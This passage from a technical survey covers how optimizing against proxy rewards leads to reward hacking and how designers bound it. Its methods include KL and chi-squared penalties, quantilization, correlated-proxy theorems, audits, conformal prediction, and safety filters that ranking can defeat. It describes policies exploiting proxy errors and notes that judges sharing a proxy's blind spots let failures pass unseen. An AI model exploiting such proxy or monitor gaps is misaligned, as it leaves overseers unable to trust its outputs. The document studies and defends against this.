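For a KL penalty, fix the penalty weight β and any error e. The policy that maximizes (average error) − β × KL multiplies each reference probability by exp(e/β) and rescales. Substituting it back gives a maximum of β log M, where M is the average of exp(e/β) under the reference distribution. Every policy therefore satisfies

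average error ≤ β × KL + β log M.

If M is at most 1, the proxy score minus the KL penalty is a lower bound on true value. M can be at most 1 only if the average error is zero or negative, so underrated answers have to offset any overrated ones. If M is greater than 1, the designer must subtract an extra β log M to keep the bound.

In the three-answer example, the best KL policy, with β = 0.21, has a penalized score of 0.568 but a true value of 0.542. M is 2.16, so the extra allowance is 0.16 and the valid guarantee is 0.41. If one answer in 10,000 were instead overrated by 10, the mean squared error would still be 0.01, but the allowance would be 8.1.

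The derivation works for any convex penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the best policy under a penalty is also the best policy against some adversarial reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the adversary's rewards for KL divergence and for a family of related divergences. That family includes half the chi-squared divergence, for which the adversary's cost is quadratic in the error.

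Brekelmans and colleagues show that, for the best penalized policy, the adversary's change to the reward makes all the actions the agent takes equally valuable. In the three-answer example with the KL penalty, the worst-case reward makes every answer worth 0.568, so changing the policy would not help.

Every convex penalty is robust against some set of errors, so robustness alone doesn't favor any particular penalty. The choice should depend on whether a penalty's set contains the errors the proxy actually makes.

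| Rule | What it guards against | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bounds | Any error of at most b(y) on each option | True value is at least the average of score − b(y) | A bias that the intervals leave out |
| Quantilization with fraction q | Any non-negative cost averaging at most k on the reference distribution | True value is at least proxy score − k/q | A higher average cost, or hidden benefits that the quantilizer drops |
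| Coverage penalty | Any error with a mean square of at most ε² | True value is at least proxy score − ε√C | A large error too rare to show up in the estimate of ε |
| KL penalty with weight β | Any error for which exp(e/β) averages at most M | True value is at least proxy score − β × KL − β log M | A heavy-tailed error, which can make M infinite |
| Early stopping | Any reward within an angle θ of the proxy | No step before the stop lowers true value | An angle larger than θ |

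Confidence bounds need a limit on the error for every option, while quantilization and the coverage penalty need a single average, which is easier to estimate but doesn't show which options have the errors.

### The mean-square set in the three-answer example

The proxy in the three-answer example has a mean squared error of 0.01. Suppose a designer knows this error, the frequencies, the proxy scores and the fact that true values lie between 0 and 1. The guaranteed value is then the proxy score minus 0.1√C.

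| Policy | Proxy score | Coverage | Guaranteed value | Largest regret | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.532 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.57 | 0.522 |
| Top 10% (quantilizer) | 0.820 | 10 | 0.504 | 0.48 | 0.720 |
| 84% good, 16% flawed | 0.832 | 10.4 | 0.510 | 0.45 | 0.674 |
| 62% good, 38% flawed | 0.877 | 19.0 | 0.441 | 0.33 | 0.492 |
| Always good | 0.800 | 11.1 | 0.467 | 0.53 | 0.800 |
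| Always flawed | 1.000 | 100 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The mixture with 84 percent good answers is the maximin policy, so it has the highest guaranteed value, and the quantilizer's guarantee is nearly as high. Always giving the good answer has a lower guarantee because the designer can't rule out that the whole error falls on that answer, which would reduce its value to 0.467. The policy that always gives the flawed answer actually gets its worst-case value.

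The mixture with 38 percent flawed answers minimizes the largest regret. If the flawed answer were worth 1, as its score suggests, the other mixtures would miss more of that value. But this mixture's true value is lower than the unoptimized model's. Minimax regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss, so a designer who mainly wants to avoid harm is better off with maximin in this example, although minimax regret did better in the elicitation experiments.

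### The best policy for a known angle

Early stopping compares only the policies along one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, assuming the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy.

Let L be the length of the proxy reward, and consider every reward of the same length within the angle θ. If a policy's point η makes an angle φ with the proxy, the worst reward tilts directly away from η. The policy's value under that reward is

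L × |η| × cos(φ + θ) = cos θ × [proxy value − L × tan θ × (part of η perpendicular to the proxy)].

For θ below 90°, cos θ is positive and the same for all policies, so the best policy maximizes the expression in brackets. The designer therefore pays for any movement that doesn't raise the proxy, and pays more as θ grows. The objective is a minimum of linear functions, which makes it concave, so a program that finds a local maximum has found the global one. (The paper's proof says "convex" by mistake. The paper also restates the objective in terms of parallel and perpendicular parts, and that version is correct only when L = 1.)

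For a single decision, this formula measures distance from a uniform choice among the options, because only the part of the reward that affects how the options rank matters. In the milder three-answer example, where the flawed answer is worth 0.7 and θ is 42.5°, the best policy gives the good answer 37.5% of the time and the flawed one 62.5%. Its true value is 0.738, compared with 0.720 at the early stopping point and 0.8 for always giving the good answer.

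The result would be the same if flawed answers were a million times rarer. A uniform choice is a reasonable neutral starting point in a small grid world, but for a language model it would mean random strings of text. Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on early stopping but not on this objective.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) again uses a reference distribution, which it calls a base policy. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal human driving. But a program that maximizes average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway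 fast while other drivers wait indefinitely.

This definition allows enormous errors in states that the base policy rarely visits. It also excludes scores that were never useful, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

Their main theorem bounds the true gain over the base policy from below. Measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Then

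true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To prove this, we standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then take the proxy minus r times the true reward. The mean square of this difference is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². The change-of-measure argument limits how far the average difference can rise under the new policy, and rearranging that bound gives the theorem.

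A training program can therefore maximize the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the true reward must have risen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement otherwise. The bound fails if the new policy reaches states that the base policy never visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

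| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

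Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every environment. Except in tomato watering, whether the penalty was on actions or occupancy mattered more than which divergence it used. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose level drifts far out of the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this drift. In RLHF with single answers, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

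The advantage over KL in RLHF was only 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. A variant that penalized only the states visited did even better in the pandemic task, and there KL beat chi-squared, −10.24 to −10.68. Picking the best weight also required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

### The exact worst case for a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all rewards with correlation r. They use Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer. In standardized units, the true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's probability ratio minus 1 splits in the same way, into z times the proxy, where z is the proxy gain, and a remainder with mean square χ² −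 z². The adversary can choose only the uncorrelated part of the reward, and does most damage by making it point against the remainder. The lowest possible true gain is therefore

rz − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²).

Only the remainder costs anything. Moving away from the base policy is free if the probability ratio rises linearly with the proxy score.

In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.50, even though the proxy is exactly right for 99 answers in 100. Most reference answers are ordinary, so quality varies little, and the single flawed answer accounts for much of the variation. For the top 10 percent, Laidlaw's formula guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.069 over the reference distribution, and the exact formula guarantees at least 0.096. The actual gain is 0.198. The exact worst case for always giving the flawed answer is a loss of 0.522, which is also the actual loss.

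The maximin policy for this set gives the good answer 84 percent of the time and the flawed one 16 percent. Its remainder is zero, so its true value is 0.675 under every objective in the set. This is higher than the 0.510 that the mean squared error guarantees, because the designer now also knows the average and standard deviation of the true values. If the flawed answer were worth −20, the correlation would be −0.44, and the score would not count as a proxy.

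The correlation is as hard to estimate as the error. A designer who audits 100 answers and finds none flawed would calculate a correlation of exactly 1, and the penalty would be zero.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize the exact worst case and compared them with policies trained using ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The table gives rewards in standard deviations, with zero as the base policy's average.

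| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies have better worst cases throughout, but their true reward was 25 percent lower in traffic, 27 percent lower in tomato watering and 35 percent lower in RLHF. In the pandemic task, max-min avoided a result worse than the base policy's. Every worst case in the table is still below zero, so the theorem does not rule out reward hacking in any of the five environments.

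Part of the improvement comes from better training of the discriminator, not from the objective. The discriminator is a second network that both methods train to estimate the probability ratios, and the original ORPO trained it too little. With more training, ORPO's worst case in tomato watering improved to −1.09, better than max-min's. These figures also exclude trajectories that reach states the base policy never visited, where the adversary could assign any reward.

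Liu and colleagues make the method less cautious by shrinking the set of possible true rewards. Their linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. In the pandemic task, this raised the true reward from 1.3 to 3.7, and the worst case over linear rewards was a gain of 0.65. But the smaller set gives a better guarantee only if it contains the true reward, and the worst case fell to −0.17 when the true reward included political cost, a feature missing from the proxy.

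### When the distribution is uncertain

*Distributionally robust* methods apply the same idea to data. Their uncertainty set contains probability distributions close to the observed one, and the program optimizes for the worst of them.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains reward models this way. The radius ρ limits how much probability the adversary may move between training examples, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The team fitted models with 2 billion parameters to 400,000 comparisons and measured how often the models preferred the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

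| Radius ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

A small radius improved results on reasoning but worsened them on hard chat questions. The average gain of 0.6 points was about the size of its standard error. A large radius made results much worse, because the adversary can then put all the weight on the few examples that the model fits worst, some of which may be mislabeled. Robustness to a different mix of examples doesn't protect against the flawed answer either, because raters would prefer that answer under any mix.

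In Bayesian optimization, the uncertain distribution is usually that of a context, a variable that affects the result but that nobody controls, such as the humidity during a chemist's experiments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (2025) starts from the upper confidence bound, a common acquisition function that adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. It then takes the lowest average of that bound over context distributions near a reference distribution. The method therefore uses optimistic estimates of the objective, which it can measure again, but assumes an unfavorable context distribution because it can't choose the context.

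The method's regret is measured against someone who knows both the objective and the true context distribution. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) uses several surrogates and proves that this kind of regret totals order γ√T after T queries, where γ is again the most information the measurements could provide. Average regret per query therefore falls as γ/√T. If γ hardly grows, reducing the average to a tenth takes about 100 times as many queries. Like similar bounds, the theorem relies on the surrogates' confidence intervals, so robustness to humidity doesn't help a chemist whose surrogate is wrong about temperature.

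A designer who can't say how large the uncertainty set should be can use robust satisficing instead. This method starts from an acceptable result, such as a yield of 70 percent, and looks for the setting that can withstand the largest disturbance and still achieve it. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) defines regret as the difference in robustness between the most robust setting and the one the program recommends. The designer has to choose a target instead of the set's size, and an ambitious target may leave no setting with any room for error.

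## Setting the parameter from data

Each of these rules leaves at least one number for the designer to choose. The theory behind a rule usually indicates what to measure.

| Rule | Number to set | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | Fraction q | Average hidden cost of reference answers, or how often they fail severely |
| Best-of-N | Number of draws N | True value of answers at each proxy rank |
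| Chi-squared penalty | Weight β | The proxy's mean squared error on reference answers, and the coverage of a good policy |
| KL penalty | Weight β | True value of the outputs at several weights |
| Lower confidence bounds | Width of the bound | Number of labels per option, plus an allowance for bias |
| Early stopping | Angle θ, or the number of falls to wait for | Expert ratings of sample behavior, or the noise in the evaluation score |
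| Bayesian optimization | Tolerance or price per query | Noise in the validation score, or the cost of an experiment |
| Bayesian decision rule | Prior | True value of a sample of top-scoring answers |

HedgeTune automates the choice of N, and EvalStop automates the decision to end a training run. Caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, requires a designer to find the penalty weight by trial and error.

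Some of these measurements use only reference answers, and the designer then relies on a theorem for a limit on what optimization can do. The alternative is to label the optimized policy's own outputs.

### Why accuracy on reference data is not enough

Designers normally judge a proxy by its error on held-out examples, which come from the reference distribution but aren't used in training. But optimization can move a policy toward outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Suppose flawed answers in the three-answer example were 100 times rarer, with good answers taking their place. The proxy would then have an R² of 0.99, so its squared error would be only about 1 percent of the variance in true value. Best-of-10,000 would still return a flawed answer 63 percent of the time.

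Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a proxy can have an R² as close to 1 as you like and still give its highest score to the worst option. They also ran experiments on design tasks where they knew every option's true value. In one task, two linear models fitted by the same method overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of randomly chosen options by more than a set tolerance. When each model was used to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 options, one never overrated the selected option by that much and the other always did.

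Across 432 fitted models, the rank correlation between R² and the regret of the chosen option was as low as 0.33 on one task. Ma and Zhao predicted regret much better with a test that imitates deployment. The model selects its top-scoring option from a random pool, and the tester checks whether a fresh random option is clearly better. With 120 such checks per model, the rank correlation with regret was between 0.80 and 0.94. Some of that agreement is automatic because the test measures almost the same thing it predicts, which is also why the test is useful.

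### Measuring the curve

A designer who can label outputs can measure the rise and fall directly:

1. Fix a range of optimization strengths in advance, from none to more than seems sensible.
2. Optimize at each strength and draw a random sample of outputs, on prompts that training didn't use.
3. Have the best available judge rate the outputs without seeing their proxy scores or the strength that produced them.
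4. Plot the average rating against strength, with a confidence interval at each point, and fit a curve.
5. Choose a strength below the estimated peak. One common rule takes the weakest setting whose average is within one standard error of the highest.
6. Label a fresh sample at the chosen strength to estimate its value.

The table applies this to best-of-N in the three-answer example, with 200 labels at each strength. It shows the averages a designer would get if the samples happened to match the true means.

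| N | Mean true value | 95% margin | Chance of a flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | ±0.014 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.572 | ±0.025 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 0.609 | ±0.032 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 0.626 | ±0.040 | 14.9% |
| 32 | 0.570 | ±0.049 | 27.5% |
| 64 | 0.420 | ±0.055 | 47.4% |

These 1,200 labels clearly show that true value has fallen by N = 64, but they can't separate N = 8 from N = 16. The one-standard-error rule selects N = 8, since its average of 0.609 is within one standard error (0.020) of the highest average. Compared with N = 16, this choice lowers true value by 0.017 and roughly halves the share of flawed answers.

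The fresh sample in step 6 guards against the optimizer's curse. Fitting a curve, such as one of the two-parameter formulas from Gao and colleagues, makes better use of the labels than comparing separate points. But a formula with the wrong shape can put the peak in the wrong place, so the designer should check that the fitted curve passes through the intervals.

### Auditing for rare, severe failures

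A sample of 200 answers has an 82 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. If such a failure would be a disaster, the designer needs a separate audit.

Suppose severe failures make up a share p of reference answers. The chance that n independent answers contain none is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np), which drops below 5 percent once np exceeds 3. So if an audit of n answers finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. A quantilizer makes any kind of answer at most 1/q times as likely, so its failure rate is at most

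3/(nq).

To keep this below 1 percent at q = 0.05, the audit needs 3/(0.01 × 0.05) = 6,000 clean answers. The same number works for best-of-20, which has the same cap on probability ratios.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

If the audit finds one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the designer would have needed about 9,500 answers to stay below 1 percent at q = 0.05.

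Auditing the quantilizer's own outputs takes far fewer labels. If 300 of them contain no failures, their failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The program has to generate about 6,000 reference answers to produce those 300, but people label only the 300. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed to audit random options grows in proportion to N, while the number needed to audit the selected options doesn't.

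The smaller audit, however, applies to only one proxy at one setting, and Ma and Zhao treat it as no longer valid once the designer retrains the proxy or the mix of cases changes. The audit of 6,000 reference answers holds for any proxy and gives a bound for every q at once. The smaller audit also requires running the optimized policy before anyone knows that it is safe. Neither audit shows that the policy found the best options. Ma and Zhao prove that, in general, any audit certifying that a selection rarely misses something much better needs a number of checks proportional to N.

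### What repeated checking does to error rates

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ, such as 5 percent. The method picks a promising policy using part of a log and tests it on the rest. It returns the policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is above the minimum, so the chance that a single test returns a policy that falls short is at most δ.

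The designer can repeat the process as new data arrive. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5 percent and ten rounds, the upper bound is 50 percent rather than 10 percent.

Looking repeatedly at a growing sample causes a similar problem. If a designer runs an ordinary 5 percent test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 19 percent. Someone who finds a failure in an audit of 6,000 answers and then extends the audit to 9,500 has also looked twice, so the bound computed from the larger sample is no longer a true 95 percent bound.

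There are several corrections:

- **Divide the error rate by the number of tests.** This is the Bonferroni correction. To certify the outputs of six settings at once, each needs about 480 clean outputs instead of 300.
- **Test the settings in a fixed order, from weakest to strongest, and stop at the first that fails.** Each test can then use the full 5 percent. To approve any unsafe setting, the designer must first approve the earliest unsafe one in the order, and that happens at most 5 percent of the time.
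- **Keep a fresh test set for the final choice.** The designer can tune freely on other data, but each test set is fresh only once.
- **Use a sequential test, which stays valid however often the designer looks.**

A sequential test works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is 1 percent or more. The designer starts with a stake of 1. Each clean output multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the failure rate is 1 percent or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The designer can therefore check after every output and approve the policy when the stake reaches 20. That takes 373 outputs if all are clean, and each failure adds about 200. Being able to check at any time requires fairly few extra outputs compared with the fixed audit of 300, which permits no failures.

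### Reusing old labels

Labeling outputs at every strength is expensive, and in medicine or robotics it means running untested policies. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates a policy's value from results collected under the reference distribution. The basic method multiplies each recorded value by the weight w = π(y)/π₀(y) and takes the average. This is right on average if the reference distribution includes everything the policy does, but a few records may carry nearly all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends watching the effective sample size,

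(Σw)² / Σw².

For a large sample of n records, the effective sample size is about n/C, where C is the policy's coverage. In the three-answer example, 1,000 labeled reference answers give an effective sample size of about 159 for evaluating best-of-14 but only 24 for best-of-100.

The effective sample size can mislead when the sample misses the rare answers that matter. Suppose 100 labeled answers include 91 ordinary, 9 good and no flawed ones. For best-of-100, the effective sample size is 9, although n/C is only 2.4. A common version of the method, which divides by the total weight, would estimate the policy's value at 0.8 when the true value is 0.293. Checking the average weight catches the error. It should be about 1, but here it is 0.37 because most of the policy's probability is on answers that the sample doesn't contain.

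Experiments confirm that the method becomes less reliable with distance. In *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020), significance tests alone approved too many bad policies when the candidates were far from the logged one, so the researchers also required a minimum effective sample size. Methods that fit a value function instead of weights also depend on coverage. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang (2026) note that researchers haven't settled on the right measure of coverage, even for linear models.

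*RoboFQE* (2026), a method for evaluating robot policies from logs, gives unreliable estimates when the log consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Two competing methods that simulate the robot's video had relative errors above 100 percent on several sets of tasks. Adding poorer attempts to the log reduced the error of all three methods.

A better estimate starts with the average proxy score of the policy's outputs and adds the average of w × (true value − proxy score) over the labeled reference answers. For best-of-100, the flawed answers have a weight of 63.4 and a frequency of 0.01, so the estimate is 0.927 − 0.634 = 0.293, which is exactly right. If the labeled sample has no flawed answers, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.927. A valid confidence interval has to allow for that. With 100 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 8 on a scale from 0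 to 1.

In *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, Fannjiang and Park (2025) use this kind of estimate to choose an optimization strength. They test every setting on a menu against a target and apply the Bonferroni correction. In a simulated protein design task with 101 settings, 5,000 held-out labels and a permitted error rate of 10 percent, their method's error rate stayed below 10 percent for every target. For many targets, the method also found an acceptable setting in every trial. Choosing by the model's predictions alone approved at least one failing setting in every trial for most targets.

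This is the best evidence so far that old labels can set the strength, but the guarantee requires known probability ratios. The simulation met that condition because it sampled each position in the protein independently from a known distribution. A language model's probabilities are also known, but the probabilities behind a hospital's records usually aren't.

### Conformal prediction for optimized outputs

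Conformal prediction gives an interval for a single output rather than for an average. In the ordinary version, the designer measures errors on held-out data and uses, for example, their 90th percentile as the margin around each new prediction. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of errors, so the interval contains the truth about 90 percent of the time.

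An optimized output comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) therefore weights each error by the ratio of the design distribution to the training distribution. Because the designs depend on the training data, the method recomputes the weights for every value the unknown result might take. The resulting interval contains the true value at least 90 percent of the time, for any model and any amount of data, provided the ratios are known and every design could have appeared in the training data.

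The intervals widen as optimization moves away from the data. When an output's own weight exceeds 10 percent of the total, the method can't rule out any value, so the interval is infinite. With the 100 labels that include no flawed answer, a flawed answer chosen by best-of-100 has 63 percent of the weight. Its interval would therefore be infinite, which is a useful warning because its proxy score is perfect.

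Fannjiang and colleagues show how to set the strength from these intervals. They designed shell proteins for a virus used in gene therapy, at strengths from 1 to 7. The average width of the intervals hardly changed between 1 and 4. At 7, more than 17 percent of the designs had infinite intervals, and they suggest a strength of 4 or 5. In another task, designing red fluorescent proteins, predicted brightness kept rising with strength. But above a strength of 2, an interval was less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein.

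The 90 percent is an average over data sets and designs, so it isn't guaranteed for each design separately. The weights are also essential. Ma and Zhao tried an ordinary, unweighted conformal lower bound that should have failed at most 20 percent of the time, but it failed for up to 99 percent of selected options. Even valid intervals can be too wide to use. When Fannjiang and Park adapted conformal prediction to their selection problem, no setting ever qualified.

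*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to a rule much like quantilization. The method caps the optimized policy's probabilities at β times those of a safe policy, rescales them, and uses calibration data to choose β for a target level of risk.

### Tests of reward-model uncertainty

Pessimistic rules for RLHF need uncertainty estimates that are about the right size. One test is whether the reward model is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts a 70 percent chance that people will prefer an answer, they prefer it about 70 percent of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, weighted by how often each prediction occurs.

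*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. Three use differences within an ensemble or its equivalent, and one uses a Bayesian formula. In the two language models whose calibration it examines in detail, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on a standard benchmark. The confidence bounds had errors below 0.01, but this measure penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so an extremely wide interval would score perfectly. No method was best throughout, and starting from a model already trained to predict preferences often mattered more than the choice of method.

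*WildReward* (2026) fits two parameters on half of a benchmark and reports a calibration error below 3 percent on the other half. Neither paper tests calibration on the outputs of a policy optimized against the reward model. If we treat the scores in the three-answer example as predictions, the proxy looks excellent, with a calibration error of 0.01, because the formula gives flawed answers a weight of only 1 percent.

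Calibration is harder on unfamiliar cases. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will turn out right, consistently overestimated success. Standard recalibration methods did poorly on competition problems outside the calibration data, though the paper's own fine-tuning method did better. A designer needs calibration among the outputs selected at each strength, and can check it using the labels from the tuning procedure.

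### One setting for all prompts or one for each?

The best strength differs between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts match the three-answer example, and the other half have good answers in place of the flawed ones. The best single N is 22, which gives an average true value of 0.691. Using N = 14 for the prompts with flawed answers and N = 100 for the others raises the average to 0.713.

The gain is modest, and it requires knowing which prompts are risky. Most prompts occur only once, so a designer can't measure a separate curve for each. Grouping prompts by topic is more realistic, but every group needs its own labels. To certify with 95 percent confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1 percent, a designer needs 300 clean outputs. To certify that rate in each of 20 groups, with 95 percent confidence that all 20 certificates are correct, the designer needs about 600 per group,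 or 12,000 in total.

The overall certificate can hide a group with a high failure rate. If 2 percent of prompts concern drug doses and 40 percent of those answers are dangerous, they add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines this problem for systems that answer only when a reliability score passes a threshold, including whether the data can support a guarantee for each group. It uses separate planning data to fix the groups in advance, because choosing them after seeing the failures would bias the test.

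A sensible compromise is to use one setting for ordinary prompts and separate, weaker settings for a few groups of prompts where failure would be severe. If a group has too few labels, the designer should keep the model close to the reference policy on those prompts. Rules based on proxy rank also adapt somewhat automatically, because a cutoff such as the top 10 percent of answers to a prompt doesn't depend on whether that prompt's scores run high or low.

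### When the safety check is itself a proxy

Many systems filter answers with a safety model before ranking them with a reward model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter makes mistakes. *Safety hacking* occurs when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

The filter lets some unsafe answers through, which the paper calls contamination, and ranking can then amplify it. For any score t, the chance of safety hacking is at least the chance that some accepted unsafe answer scores above t and no accepted safe answer does. If unsafe answers are relatively more common at the highest scores, this chance approaches 1 as the number of draws N grows, however rare unsafe answers are overall. If a share ε of answers is unsafe, about 1/ε draws can be enough to make an unsafe answer the likely outcome,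 even when both proxies have tiny average errors.

The paper also bounds the amplification using coverage, which it measures relative to the answers that pass the filter. If a share κ of those is unsafe, a policy with coverage C returns an unsafe answer with probability at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

With κ = 1 percent and C = 10, the bound is 31 percent. It doesn't depend on N, but it can't fall below κ. An audit should therefore sample from the answers that pass the filter. In the paper's toy example, unsafe answers that pass the filter make up 1 percent of all answers but 2.5 percent of the accepted ones.

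Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 adversarial prompts, generating 256 answers to each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used a separate classifier to label answers as safe or unsafe.

| Reward model | Method | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Filter, then best-of-N | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | Filter, then best-of-N | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Skywork | Filter, then chi-squared penalty | – | 8.7% |

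More draws made the system less safe with the Beaver reward model but safer with Skywork, although the answers and the filter were the same. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, so the reward model determined which one was selected. Skywork usually ranked a safe answer first, so limiting the optimization with a chi-squared penalty did slightly worse than best-of-N. A designer therefore has to measure the filter and the reward model together. These experiments don't reach the extreme scores that the theorem concerns, so a reward model that is safe at N = 256 could still fail at a much larger N.

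### When the judge shares the proxy's blind spots

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier that measured safety in that experiment is another proxy. Every procedure that relies on labels has this weakness. If flawed answers fool the judge in the three-answer example, the measured curve rises at every N, and the tuning procedure picks N = 64, where the true value is 0.42. An audit of 6,000 reference answers would include about 60 flawed ones and detect none of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that systematic bias in well-covered cases doesn't show up as uncertainty, so neither larger samples nor pessimism helps.

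If the judge recognizes a share s of severe failures, the audit bound becomes 3/(nsq). If the judge catches half of them, the audit needs 12,000 clean answers instead of 6,000 to reach the same bound. The designer can estimate s by mixing in answers with known flaws, but this covers only kinds of flaws somebody has thought of.

A blind spot shared by the proxy and the judge affects the audit of 300 selected outputs more than an audit of reference answers. Suppose both miss the same half of all severe failures and detect the other half. An audit of reference answers will find the detectable half, which reveals that something is wrong. Optimization removes the detectable failures and promotes the undetected ones, so an audit of the selected outputs may find nothing even if most of them are failures.

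Better evidence must come from a source with different errors, such as running the code, checking a citation or following up on a patient. Where no such source exists, a cap on probability ratios still limits failures that nobody can recognize in a single answer, because the cap needs no labels. The reference system's record can then replace the judge. If an ordinary model has given a million independent answers without causing a disaster that people would have noticed afterward, the 95 percent upper bound on its disaster rate is 3 in a million. Quantilizing it at q = 0.05 on similar prompts keeps the rate below 6 in 100,000.
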